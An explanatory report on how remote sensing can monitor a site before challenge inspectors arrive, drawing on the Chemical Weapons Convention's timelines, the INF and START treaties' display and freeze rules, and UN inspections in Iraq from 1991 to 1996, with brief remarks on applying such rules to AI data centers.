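# Watching a site from above before challenge inspectors arrive

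## The waiting period between the demand and the inspectors' arrival

In a challenge inspection, one state (the requesting state) names a suspected site on the territory of another (the inspected state) and demands an inspection. The inspected state has no right to refuse. Arms control negotiators devised the procedure mainly for sites that governments have not declared, because routine inspections never reach them.

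After a state demands an inspection, the inspectors have to fly in, settle the boundaries of the site and travel to it. The waiting period starts when the inspected state learns where they are going and ends when they reach the perimeter, the line around the site from which they watch its exits. A government with something to hide can use those hours to truck evidence away. No inspector is near the site yet, so outsiders have to rely mostly on satellites, aircraft and other remote sensors to learn about departing vehicles. AI data centers would have the same waiting period if states agreed to limit large-scale computing and to inspect suspected violations on demand.

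The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, sets a detailed timetable for the wait. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty for its 193 member states. As of July 2025, none of them had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States with suspicions have preferred other routes, such as the ad hoc work of OPCW teams in Syria and elsewhere. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a formal request for clarification, a step short of a challenge inspection. Russia answered eight days later, and France wrote again in May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524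 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows.

Evidence about the timing comes from the treaty text and from exercises. Several countries have held trial challenge inspections, with teams of about ten people. At a workshop, 28 experts from eight countries talked through the inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex, the "Chamberlain Facility", in an invented country, with a clock time for each step. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes the scenario and a summary of the discussion.

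### From the demand to the naming of the site

Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives every member the right to have an inspection conducted "anywhere without delay" on another member's territory, and obliges the other member to permit it. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and, at the same time, to the Executive Council of 41 member states. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires three quarters of all council members, or 31 votes. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, and a member's absence in effect counts as a vote for the inspection. The workshop participants thought a successful blocking vote extremely unlikely.

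The request must give the country, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation, the name of the requesting state's observer and the point of entry (the airport or border post where the team will enter). The requesting state can withhold the site's location until shortly before the Director-General has to pass it on, at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry.

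A government may know that it has been accused before it knows which site the inspectors want to see. The workshop participants thought it unrealistic to expect the request to stay secret, because a council member could tell the accused government, or the preparations in The Hague could give it away. They advised the requesting state to withhold the name and location of the site for as long as it usefully could. This has limited value against a guilty government because, as Tucker notes, a state that is breaking the treaty at the site knows where the violation is and may start clearing up as soon as it hears of the request. In the scenario, the United States delivers its request at 7:45 a.m. on July 1, and the Director-General names the site at 4:00 a.m. on July 2. A leak on the first morning would have added about 20 hours to the warning.

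Naming the site late also lets the requesting state largely decide when the clock starts, and this second use matters more for overhead watching. The state can photograph the site for weeks, wait for a day with a clear forecast and good satellite passes, and only then send the coordinates. A state that asks for clarification first gives up part of this advantage, because the accused government gets up to ten days to answer. The workshop participants also warned that asking could prompt that government to remove evidence.

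### Counting the hours

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the deadlines, most of which run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. The times here start instead when the inspected state learns the location (hour 0), which is more useful for studying the waiting period, and are based on the minimum 12 hours' notice.

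| Hour | What happens, or must have happened | Record of vehicles leaving the site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspected state learns the location | None required |
| 12 | The team reaches the point of entry | None required |
| 24 | The inspected state must have begun recording vehicle exits | The inspected state's own |
| 36 | The team must be at the perimeter, if the site is a declared facility | The inspectors' own, at declared facilities |
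| 48 | The team must be at the perimeter of any other site | The inspectors' own |
| 120 | The inspected state must have given access inside the perimeter | The inspectors' own |

The wait between landing and arrival at the perimeter is long partly because the two sides may disagree about where the perimeter runs. The requesting state proposes a line at least 10 meters outside any building or security fence that it wants included. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours from the team's landing to propose another line, which must enclose the whole of the first. If they still disagree, the inspected state must take the team to its alternative line by hour 48, and the two sides can continue negotiating there for another 72 hours. After that, the alternative line becomes final. The 72 hours end at hour 120, when access is also due.

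The process moves faster at sites a government has already declared under the treaty. The team must reach the perimeter by hour 36, and for most declared facilities the briefing before access may last no more than three hours.

The notice must be at least twelve hours. Part X sets no maximum, although the team has to arrive in the shortest time possible. If the notice is *n* hours, the inspected state must begin recording by hour *n* + 12, the team must reach an undeclared site by hour *n* + 36, and access must follow by hour *n* + 108. The deadlines depend on when the team actually lands, so a late aircraft extends the time without any record by the length of the delay.

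Such delays are a practical worry. In its 2025 update, the OPCW reported that 51 member states had not yet designated points of entry and that 20 had given no usable information about visas for its inspectors. It also asked for more agreements on air transport at short notice. The Director-General can withhold the location while staff in The Hague sort out these problems. But once the inspected state has the coordinates, any further delay gives it more warning.

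The workshop scenario gives a fair idea of the delays. The Director-General gives 12 hours and 20 minutes' notice, and the flight lands 40 minutes late, at hour 13. It carries only four inspectors because the airlines had few free seats. The hosts put them in an airport hotel and refuse to let them leave for the site until the other 26 inspectors have landed and officials have examined the equipment. The two sides agree on a perimeter 28 hours after the first landing, although the treaty ends such talks after 24. After a five-hour bus ride, the team arrives near the site at hour 46. The hosts then insist on their full 108 hours from the first landing, so nobody from the OPCW goes inside until hour 121.

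### Who records the departing vehicles

For the first 24 hours, the treaty requires no one to record what leaves the site. An innocent government might film the gates from the start to clear its name, but a guilty one can send trucks out for a full day without having to account for them. Some missile treaties left a much smaller gap because they required movement at the site to stop soon after the demand.

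From hour 24, the inspected state has to collect "factual information" on every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the perimeter named in the request, and hand it over when the inspectors arrive. This can be traffic logs, photographs or video recordings, so a written list without pictures appears to satisfy the rule. The inspected state may instead let a few inspectors go ahead of the team and keep the record themselves. The team leader in the scenario has instructions to negotiate for this, but Tucker points out that the inspected state has no legal duty to agree. At an undeclared site, the inspectors may therefore get only the inspected state's own record of the vehicles that left during the second 24 hours.

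The inspectors begin monitoring exits when they reach the perimeter. They identify the vehicle exits, keep logs, and photograph and film the traffic from a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. They may also visit other parts of the perimeter under escort to check that nothing is leaving there. At the Chamberlain Facility, which has three road gates and a rail gate, the team puts two people at each active gate and sets up another post on a highway bridge overlooking the fence along the river.

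The inspectors may also search departing vehicles, subject to what the treaty calls managed access. The inspected state can shield things it considers sensitive, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Inspectors may not search personal passenger vehicles leaving the site, the people in them, or anything entering the site. Private cars are still logged, but because inspectors cannot open the trunk, anything that fits inside can get past them even after hour 48. This loophole is modest for drums of chemicals or artillery shells, but wider for documents, samples and small, valuable equipment.

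Until the inspected state opens the site, the inspectors can see only the gates and whatever else is visible from outside the fence. They can miss a truck moving between buildings behind a warehouse. At an undeclared site, this stage may last three days.

### Looking down on the site

The inspectors have no right to fly over the site. Under paragraph 40 of Part X, the inspected state "may" grant aerial access if the team asks, so it can refuse without breaking a rule. The requesting state's satellites, however, need no permission to pass overhead.

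In arms control treaties, "national technical means" are the satellites and other remote sensors of its own that a state uses to check that others are keeping an agreement. In the 1970s, for example, the United States counted Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs. The sensors that matter for a challenged site fall into three groups.

Optical imagery records reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. On a clear morning it can show six trucks parked at a loading dock, but it does not work at night or through cloud.

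A radar satellite sends down pulses and records their echoes, so it can take pictures in darkness and through cloud. A picture taken at 2 a.m. under cloud could show that a row of steel containers has gone since the previous night. Radar pictures are harder to interpret than ordinary photographs, and a moving truck may appear smeared or in the wrong place.

Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. It can show that a building usually cold at midnight is giving off heat. Thick cloud blocks this radiation, and thermal images taken from orbit generally show much less detail than optical ones.

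The detail in a picture depends on its resolution, usually given as the width of ground one pixel covers. At 30 centimeters per pixel, a truck 15 meters long and 2.5 meters wide covers about 50 pixels by 8, enough for an analyst to recognize it as a truck. At 10 meters per pixel, the same truck is less than two pixels long and can't be distinguished from the pavement.

Timing also limits what satellites can record. The revisit interval is the time between two chances for a satellite, or a group of satellites, to image the same place. With one chance a day, a truck that arrives an hour after the satellite has passed, loads for 40 minutes and leaves will not appear in any image. Not every chance produces a usable look, meaning an image clear and sharp enough to answer the analyst's question. An image with cloud over the loading yard is useless for counting trucks, even if the rest of the site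 is clear. The number of usable looks in 48 hours depends on the satellites, the latitude and the weather.

Even a few images could help to test the inspected state's own record. If a picture from hour 30 shows a tanker truck on the road outside the main gate, heading away, and the log for that hour lists no departure, the inspectors can ask about that truck. The treaty allows the requesting state to submit any additional information it thinks necessary, but it probably would not hand over its best pictures. The workshop participants thought governments were unlikely to disclose sensitive intelligence willingly, and expected anything the Executive Council discussed to leak. They saw more promise in material from open sources.

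Analysts also need a baseline, a record of the site's normal activity, to judge whether a picture of trucks shows anything unusual. If eight trucks a day have visited a factory for the past three months, 30 trucks on the night after hour 0 deserve an explanation. A signature is an outwardly visible sign of an activity, such as a line of trucks or a warm roof.

In the Chamberlain scenario, part of the American case against the plant is infrared imagery of night-time work that is abnormal for the complex. Most of the site operates from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., five days a week, so heat from a production building at midnight is suspicious. But the waste-treatment facility in the northeast corner runs around the clock, so heat there at the same hour is routine. An analyst with only one night's image could easily mistake one for the other, so it matters that the requesting state can start taking pictures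 long before it names the site.

Comparing images with a baseline can show that a site has changed, but not why, and a site may look busy during the waiting period for lawful reasons. The treaty lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the methods listed in Part X include removing sensitive papers from offices and shrouding equipment. John Walker of the British Foreign Office, who presented the lessons of British trial inspections to the workshop, called careful site preparation essential for the host. An honest government may well send vans to the site on the first night. From orbit, they would look the same as vans sent to remove evidence, so someone would still have to ask the hosts where the vans went and what they carried.

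## Missile treaties that required displays for satellites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, satellites can photograph only what happens to be in the open when they pass over. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow made satellite pictures more useful by placing duties on the state being watched. On request, that state had to bring missiles out from under their roofs. Once inspectors had named a site, the state had to keep its missiles there until the inspectors arrived. It also promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide things from them.

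Three treaties contain different combinations of these duties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, cut the two sides' long-range missiles and heavy bombers. New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits.

### Displays on request

Satellites could count missile silos because silos don't move. Missiles on trucks were harder to count because they can move and spend much of the time in garage-like shelters that look the same from above whether full or empty.

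Under Article XII of the INF Treaty, as reproduced by the Reagan Library (1987), one side could name one of the other's bases and request a display. Within six hours, the other side had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters there, drive out the missiles on their launchers and leave them in plain view. Everything had to stay in place until 12 hours after the request arrived, so the display lasted only six hours if the watched state took the full six to prepare.

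The rule applied to bases for truck-mounted missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers, even though the treaty did not ban those missiles. This was probably because the treaty let each side build a longer-range missile with a stage "outwardly similar to" a stage of a banned one. A banned missile could therefore have sat in a shelter at a permitted base without anyone noticing from above.

Each side could request displays six times a year, at one base at a time. This right was to end when a treaty on long-range weapons entered into force or after three years, whichever came first. The INF Treaty entered into force in June 1988, so the right ended by June 1991. START I did not enter into force until December 1994, which left about three and a half years without displays.

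The US State Department's *START Treaty* contains a broader version of the rule. The requesting side could choose among three kinds of display:

- **Truck-mounted missiles:** The watched state opened the shelter roofs and parked the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them. One request could cover up to 10 percent of its deployed launchers of this kind, all at a single base.
- **Missile trains:** It pulled whole trains out of their shelters, at up to eight parking sites and no more than two in any one garrison.
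- **Heavy bombers:** It brought out every bomber at one air base, except those that it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations.

A display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it. Each side could make seven requests a year and could not pick the same base or parking site more than twice. If it used all seven on truck-mounted missiles, it could see at most 70 percent of them in a year.

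Both treaties guaranteed a six-hour window, and the requesting side chose when it fell. If its best satellite passed over the base at 10:30 a.m., it had to send the request between 10:30 the previous night and 4:30 that morning under the INF Treaty, or between 4:30 and 10:30 p.m. the day before under START I. Either way, it needed a weather forecast for less than a day ahead. A wrong forecast could waste a request. Under START I, the requesting side got a request back if circumstances beyond the watched state's control prevented the display, but not if cloud blocked the view.

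A more serious weakness was that the displays were better at confirming that the declared missiles existed than at finding extra ones. Neither article stopped movement between the request and the display, so a government with one missile too many had six hours under the INF Treaty, or 12 under START I, to drive it out of the base. A satellite might photograph the launcher on the road, but launchers also left their bases for lawful reasons.

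START I also let either side suspend the displays. Exercises that scattered mobile missiles from their bases could last 30 days, during which the other side could not request displays at those bases. An "operational dispersal" of a country's forces could suspend all displays and inspections, with no limit on its length or frequency. According to an agreed statement on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, "in practice they will occur rarely". After a dispersal, the other side could make two extra requests for displays within 30 days. The list of rights that a dispersal could suspend does not include the use of satellites, so the ban on interfering with them stayed in force.

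Displays could not help during the waiting period. Once inspectors had named a site, START I did not allow a request for a display there until they had finished and left. But a side could request a display first, photograph the open shelters, and name the same base for inspection as soon as the display ended. That would have given analysts a fresh count to compare with what the inspectors found, and would have used one display and one inspection from the yearly quotas.

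### Stopping movement before inspectors arrived

During the waiting period, the treaties relied on a freeze, called pre-inspection restrictions. The freeze worked partly because the inspected state learned the location so late.

For a short-notice INF inspection, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival. It named the airport, the inspectors and the time at which it would reveal the site, but not the site. It had to set that time between four and 24 hours after the expected landing, or up to 48 hours after it in the first round of inspections, which checked the two sides' opening declarations. The inspected state therefore knew for at least 20 hours that an inspection was coming without knowing where. It could narrow down the possible sites a little, because the team had to use the airport closest to the site, which in the Soviet Union meant Moscow or Irkutsk.

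Once the team named the site, the inspected state had one hour to stop all treaty-covered missiles, missile stages, launchers and support equipment from leaving. It had to get the team there within nine hours of the naming. These items could therefore leave freely during the first hour. For up to eight hours after that, removing them was illegal, but no inspector was there to see it.

The INF freeze ended when the team arrived. Inspectors could then patrol the perimeter and stand at the exits, and any vehicle that could carry a treaty item had to be searched before leaving. These rights applied during the inspection, but an opening briefing of up to an hour did not count as part of it, so the text seems to leave a short gap. The US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* avoided this gap by keeping the freeze in place until the briefing and other preliminaries were over.

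START I made another change that mattered more for satellites. The INF freeze covered the missiles and their equipment, so a closed truck could lawfully leave if it carried nothing forbidden, and no satellite could check. At most missile sites, START I also barred containers, closed vehicles and covered objects from leaving if they were large enough to hold a missile or any other item the inspectors had come to check. An analyst who saw such a truck leave in hour 5 no longer had to know what was in it to recognize a violation.

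"Large enough" meant that every dimension was at least 97 percent of the item's corresponding dimension. Analysts using satellite images could tell a missile transporter from a delivery van, but they could not apply the 97 percent rule to borderline cases. For an object two meters wide, 3 percent is six centimeters, a fifth of a pixel in an image with 30-centimeter pixels.

The rules depended on the purpose of the inspection. When inspectors came to count the warheads on a missile, the inspected state could not open closed silo doors, begin removing missiles from their launchers, or move missile submarines out of the waters around the base. It could still do emergency work on a launcher, missile or submarine. For routine inspections at bases for truck-mounted missiles, the state also had to bring launchers back from the field within 24 hours of the base being named, except those in maintenance,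 moving to another base or unable to return. It then had 24 hours, instead of nine, to bring the inspectors to the base.

New START kept the freeze, along with a loophole from START I. Some missile bases consist of several separate areas connected by military or public roads. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, vehicles on those roads were exempt from the freeze and from inspection until they reached one of the areas. A picture of a missile canister on the road would therefore not by itself prove a violation. Analysts had to compare it with the site diagrams, on which the two sides marked the connecting roads.

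The difference from the Chemical Weapons Convention is large. Times in the table start when the inspected state learns the location. For the convention, they are based on the minimum 12 hours' notice.

| | INF Treaty | START I | Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the inspected state learns the location | After the team lands | After the team lands | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
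| Ban on taking suspect items away | From hour 1 | From hour 1 | None |
| Deadline for the team to reach the site | Hour 9 | Hour 9 in most cases | Hour 48 |

A large closed truck's departure in hour 5 would have violated START I but would only be a reason to ask questions under the convention.

The freeze cut the time for lawful movement to an hour and made one good picture from the next eight hours much stronger evidence, though the gaps between satellite passes remained.

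### Interference and concealment

All three treaties required each side to use its own national technical means to check compliance, and not to interfere with the other's. The US government's article-by-article analysis of New START, on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, lists destroying, blinding or jamming a satellite as examples of interference. The treaties protected only satellites and sensors used in line with generally recognized principles of international law.

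A second clause banned "concealment measures" that impeded verification by these means, but the exceptions were wide enough that neither side always had to leave its missiles where satellites could see them. The INF Treaty allowed cover and concealment within deployment areas as part of normal training, maintenance and operations. START I and New START exempted concealment practices at missile bases, as well as shelters that protected weapons from the weather. According to the US analysis, a stricter ban would have disrupted normal operations.

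The concealment ban was stricter at test ranges, where START I and New START barred the two sides from hiding missiles, their launchers or which missile went with which launcher. The exceptions at ordinary bases are a good reason for displays on request. If a state may keep its missiles under a roof all year, a rule that makes it open the roof for six hours lets satellites see them when the ban does not.

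The INF Treaty also required an inspected state that destroyed a missile shelter to dig up or blow up its foundations and leave the remains visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited. The remains were far easier to photograph than a truck, because a satellite whose view was blocked by cloud could try again the next week.

The exceptions would be a problem for a suspected chemical plant or a data center, because a roof that keeps rain off a loading dock also hides what workers put into the trucks. It would be hard to call the roof a concealment measure if the owner built it years before any accusation. A tarpaulin put up an hour after the demand would be easier to challenge, provided the treaty banned it.

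### Large, countable and declared objects

These duties suited the missiles covered by the INF Treaty and START I unusually well. A long-range missile needs a big vehicle, and few other loads look like one, so the freeze could let ordinary cars and vans through without letting missiles out. By contrast, a chemical sample fits in a pocket, and a rack of AI servers would fit in an ordinary delivery truck. A treaty that borrowed the START rule and set the limit at the size of a rack would therefore stop much of a data center's normal goods traffic.

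Both sides had also told each other how many missiles they had and where. Analysts could check a display against the declared number. If a base was supposed to have nine launchers and ten stood in the open, the tenth needed explaining. The INF Treaty also banned the missiles from being anywhere except at listed places or in transit between them. A missile on the road could still be lawful, because transit could take up to 25 days and the other side might not hear of it until 48 hours after it ended. During a freeze, however, the missile could not lawfully leave the named site.

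Inspections were also fast in large part because the sites had been declared. The INF Treaty took each site's boundaries from an agreed document, and START I took them from diagrams exchanged by the two sides. This meant that nobody had to argue about the perimeter after the inspectors landed, which can take a day or more under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Even for missiles, factories were harder to monitor from above, because closed trucks and railcars routinely leave them. The INF negotiators relied on resident inspectors there instead of satellites. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors outside the fence of the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for as long as 13 years, and the Soviet Union could do the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. Any vehicle that could hold an intermediate-range missile or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate with no more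 than one road and one rail line. The inspectors could weigh and measure departing vehicles, and sensors covered up to two other exits. This cost far more than occasional satellite pictures, but it worked at night and under cloud.

The biggest limit on these duties was that they applied only to listed places. START I allowed "suspect-site inspections" to check for secret assembly of mobile missiles, and the one-hour freeze applied to them. But inspectors could go only to facilities that the two sides had agreed to make available, mainly plants that made large missiles or plants where permanent monitoring had ended. They could not choose an undeclared warehouse. Satellites could still photograph the warehouse, but its owner had no duty to open the roof or keep trucks from leaving. Challenge inspections are meant for such places, so a treaty that imposed a freeze there would have to define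 in advance which vehicles it stopped and where the provisional boundary ran.

### What ended in February 2026

New START entered into force on February 5, 2011, for ten years, and in February 2021 the United States and Russia extended it for five more (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). The treaty allowed no further extension and ended in February 2026. Its end removed the last US-Russian treaty limits on long-range nuclear weapons, along with its bans on interference and concealment and its freeze before inspections.

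The two sides also lost the right to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at other facilities. START I had allowed 28, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, though New START's base inspections combined two of the older kinds. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

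The displays on request had ended long before. START I expired in December 2009, and New START's article on national technical means kept the bans on interference and concealment but did not require either side to open roofs. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew. American and Russian satellites still pass over the same bases, but these treaties no longer require either government to leave a missile in view or keep it in place for inspectors.

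## Iraq, 1991 to 1998: vehicles leaving as inspectors approached

The two governments bound by the missile treaties had negotiated them, but Iraq accepted inspections in April 1991 as a condition of a ceasefire, after a US-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. The council gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for everything else. UNSCOM also chose the undeclared sites that the nuclear inspectors visited.

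An exchange of letters in May 1991 let the inspectors enter any place in Iraq without notice and photograph it from the air. Tucker (1996), drawing on his time as an UNSCOM inspector, called these the most intrusive rights that international inspectors had ever had in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. The terms gave Iraq no waiting period before an inspection, but its guards could still delay inspectors by keeping a gate shut, as they did for 17 days at the Agriculture Ministry in 1992.

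### What the satellites had shown

The first nuclear team spent May 15 to 21, 1991, in Iraq, much of it at the bombed Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Iraqi crews had cleared parts of the site so thoroughly that the inspectors often couldn't tell what the buildings had been for. Much of the equipment was gone, and Iraq had not said where most of it was, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991).

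American satellites had photographed part of the removal. David Kay, an American IAEA official who helped lead the second team, described the pictures in *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000). Shortly before the first team arrived, US analysts saw Iraqi crews burying a large amount of material beside Tuwaitha. They took this for a clean-up of bomb damage and didn't mention it to the inspectors. As the team was boarding its flight home, an analyst noticed that the crews were digging the objects up and moving them. During the war, he had studied pictures of another site, which nobody had identified as nuclear. Kay called it "real luck" that the analyst remembered seeing the same odd shapes there.

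People often bury rubble at bombed sites, so a single picture would have meant little. The pictures became suspicious because the burying and digging matched the inspectors' travel dates and the same shapes appeared at two places. The analysts still did not know what the objects were. According to Tucker, an informant helped identify the large saucers in the images as the magnets of calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. Heavier ions follow a wider curve than lighter ones, so separate collectors can catch each kind. The lighter kind can be used in a bomb. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then switched to more efficient methods, so few of its analysts knew what one looked like.

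Kay and his colleagues wanted to show the photographs to Iraqi officials and ask for the objects. The US government refused because it guarded satellite pictures almost as closely as its codes, so the Iraqis could say they had no idea what the inspectors were talking about. Kay understood that President George H. W. Bush had made the decision himself, though Kay had no direct knowledge of this.

### Abu Ghraib, June 22 to 26

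The second team, 18 people from eight countries led by Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, arrived on June 22. According to the United States, the equipment was by then in army barracks at Abu Ghraib, outside Baghdad. The IAEA normally told governments a day or two ahead where its inspectors would go, and its director general, Hans Blix, had kept to this rule in Iraq. At a meeting late that evening, the team told the Iraqis where it wanted to go the next morning.

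On June 23, the escorts drove the inspectors to a different place and insisted it was the right one, until the team produced a GPS receiver, which was still rare. Guards then kept the inspectors out of the barracks, but the inspectors could hear equipment moving inside. Kay and two others drove along the fence, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover and saw objects of the right shape over some bamboo. They talked their way into the neighboring base and took more photographs from a rooftop before security men made them leave.

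The team visited other sites on June 24 and tried Abu Ghraib again on June 25, without success. When Iraq opened the barracks at 7 a.m. on June 26, about 80 hours after the late-night meeting, the equipment was gone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state can legally keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for more than 80 hours.

The Security Council met the same day, and its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) includes the American and Iraqi accounts of what happened. The US delegate described work crews "frantically removing the equipment" while officials barred the inspectors, who at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. That morning, council members had attended a briefing on the evidence, and some had seen photographs. The United States had thus shown diplomats in New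 York the kind of evidence it would not let Kay show the Iraqis.

Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir Al-Anbari, said that the delay had lasted one day and had practical causes: the war had destroyed the telephone network, June 22 was the first day of the Feast of the Sacrifice, and the officer in charge had no orders to let anyone in. He argued that if Iraq had wanted to hide something, it would not have waited more than 80 days after the resolution. But someone had managed to organize work crews and heavy vehicles during the holiday, as the British delegate also pointed out.

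### Fallujah, June 28

Blix called back Zifferero and several others, which left Kay with about half a dozen people. Meanwhile, US analysts had found some of the objects, lost track of them and found them again. The analysts now placed these objects at a military transport base at Fallujah, farther along the highway from Abu Ghraib.

Kay expected the Iraqis to move the equipment again if he gave them a day's notice. The hotel rooms were bugged, so on the evening of June 27 the inspectors discussed their plans while walking beside noisy roads. Kay then told the Iraqis that the team would drive "toward" the area it had already visited, which was true but left out the final stop.

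The next morning, Kay's driver overtook the Iraqi escorts, who pulled them over and made them get back in line. Kay had only a coded description of the base, with the landmarks on the wrong side of the highway, and his car overshot the gate by up to 300 meters. The driver made a U-turn across the median, and Kay reached the gate before the escorts or the rest of his team.

The base commander refused to let the inspectors in but allowed three of them to climb a water tower inside the fence. Kay believed the commander did not know what security officials had stored on his base. Ninety seconds into the inspectors' video, large clouds of dust rise behind the base. Analysts had assured Kay that the base had three exits, all at the front, but they had missed an emergency exit at the back that was too small to show in their pictures. Tank transporters were carrying the magnets out through it. Kay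 sent three people around the base to photograph the convoy, which had more than 85 vehicles.

Kay had also asked the Iraqis not to move any vehicles or equipment until the inspection was over. His request was much like the freeze in the missile treaties, but the soldiers ignored it. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991) reports that they fired small arms into the air as inspectors tried to photograph the loaded trucks, and condemns Iraq's conduct as a flagrant violation of Resolution 687.

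### The tip and the photographs

It isn't clear how old the satellite information was when Kay used it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) reported that a satellite had watched cranes load the magnets onto transporters, and that within hours Washington sent Kay a coded message through the inspectors' logistics base in Bahrain. The article has the team entering both sites the next day, but UN records put the visits to Abu Ghraib and Fallujah two days apart. Kay says in the Kay and Sutterlin interview that he was already hiding his destination on the evening of June 27, so the tip was at least a night old when he reached the gate. It was still accurate because the convoy had not moved, but the trucks began to leave within minutes of the inspectors climbing the tower.

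The ground photographs added detail that the satellite pictures lacked. According to the IAEA, inspectors saw and photographed coils, pole pieces and vacuum chambers, all parts of a calutron, as the Iraqis tried to remove them. The UN could also show these pictures to anyone, including Iraq. Satellite images of trucks are much weaker evidence without such close-ups, and in 2002 US analysts misread Iraqi truck movements as a clean-up of weapons sites.

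Photographing the convoy did not stop it, and on June 30 Blix, UNSCOM's chairman Rolf Ekeus and the UN official Yasushi Akashi flew to Baghdad to demand the equipment. Pérez de Cuéllar (1991), *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991*, contains their findings. On July 1 and 2, Iraq invited the inspectors to look at equipment in Fallujah, but the objects from June 28 were not among it. The head of Iraq's atomic energy commission still denied that the commission had ever had a program to enrich uranium. The three officials did get a promise that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles, which would have helped Kay a few days earlier.

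The IAEA's case for a secret enrichment program also rested on buildings, which are harder to remove than equipment. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, one hall had an electricity supply of more than 100 megawatts, purified cooling water, and heavy cranes. Iraq said it made transformers there, but the hall lacked the equipment to shape metal and wind coils. Before the war, analysts had missed the plant's importance partly because they saw no security fence or power supply. Tucker explains that the electricity came through an underground cable from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometers away. The plant needed no fence of its own because it stood inside a large military zone.

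### The U-2 and the helicopters

Kay had no aircraft overhead in June 1991 and later said that one would have made his work much easier. That September, a U-2 spy plane lent by the United States began regular high-altitude flights over Iraq for UNSCOM from a base in Saudi Arabia. Before each flight, UNSCOM told the US government which places it wanted photographed, and afterwards it received the developed film.

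Having its own U-2 film let UNSCOM avoid several problems with satellite pictures. Their resolution was secret, so US officials showed them only to the chairman's office and chief inspectors, and UNSCOM's staff could not keep them for study. Pictures of a particular site might also arrive too late. UNSCOM could use the U-2 film to build a baseline, and by 1996 its analysts in New York were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections themselves.

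The film was less useful during a standoff, because the plane had to land and technicians had to develop the pictures before anyone could study them. Inspectors at the gate could not use a picture of trucks taken at noon to follow those trucks at five past twelve.

UNSCOM used three helicopters for low-level photography, with handheld still and video cameras. During a surprise inspection, the team on the ground told workers not to leave, while helicopters hovered around the perimeter to check that nobody removed equipment. The helicopters could stay for much of the critical period.

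Iraq found ways to weaken this arrangement. It demanded 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights to distant sites, saying that it had to stand down its air defenses. UNSCOM named a large block of airspace instead of the site, but this still warned anyone hiding something inside the block. Iraq also threatened a few times to fire on helicopters that came near presidential palaces and other secure areas.

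The inspectors also lost the element of surprise. After 1992, they repeatedly raided suspected hiding places and found nothing. Tucker partly blames Iraqi agents, who tapped telephones, bugged offices and planted informers in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. When General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's arms programs, defected in 1995, he recognized Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents. Tucker describes several sites that looked as though workers had swept them clean before the inspectors came. If they had, the waiting period had begun without the inspectors knowing it. But an empty building could also mean that Iraq had nothing left to hide there, and pictures of the outside could not show which explanation was right.

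### Visits intended to provoke a reaction

An overhead camera cannot record a missile part in a basement, but it may record the truck that takes the part away. Iraq had thousands of buildings to hide things in, and Tucker thought that only "saturation" monitoring could force it to move its hidden weapons and so expose them. The UN had far too few people for that. From 1996, UNSCOM instead sent teams to ministries and military sites that it suspected of helping to hide weapons, partly to see how Iraq would react.

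On March 8, 1996, a 43-member team came to search a building of the Ministry of Irrigation in Baghdad for missile documents. Iraq kept it outside for 18 hours. The inspectors camped around the building and photographed everyone who went in or out, but when a smaller group entered, it found an incinerator burning. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that any incriminating papers had probably been destroyed. Iraq's UN ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, said, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." Watching the exits could not have stopped anyone from burning papers inside, and a picture of the smoke would not have shown what was burning.

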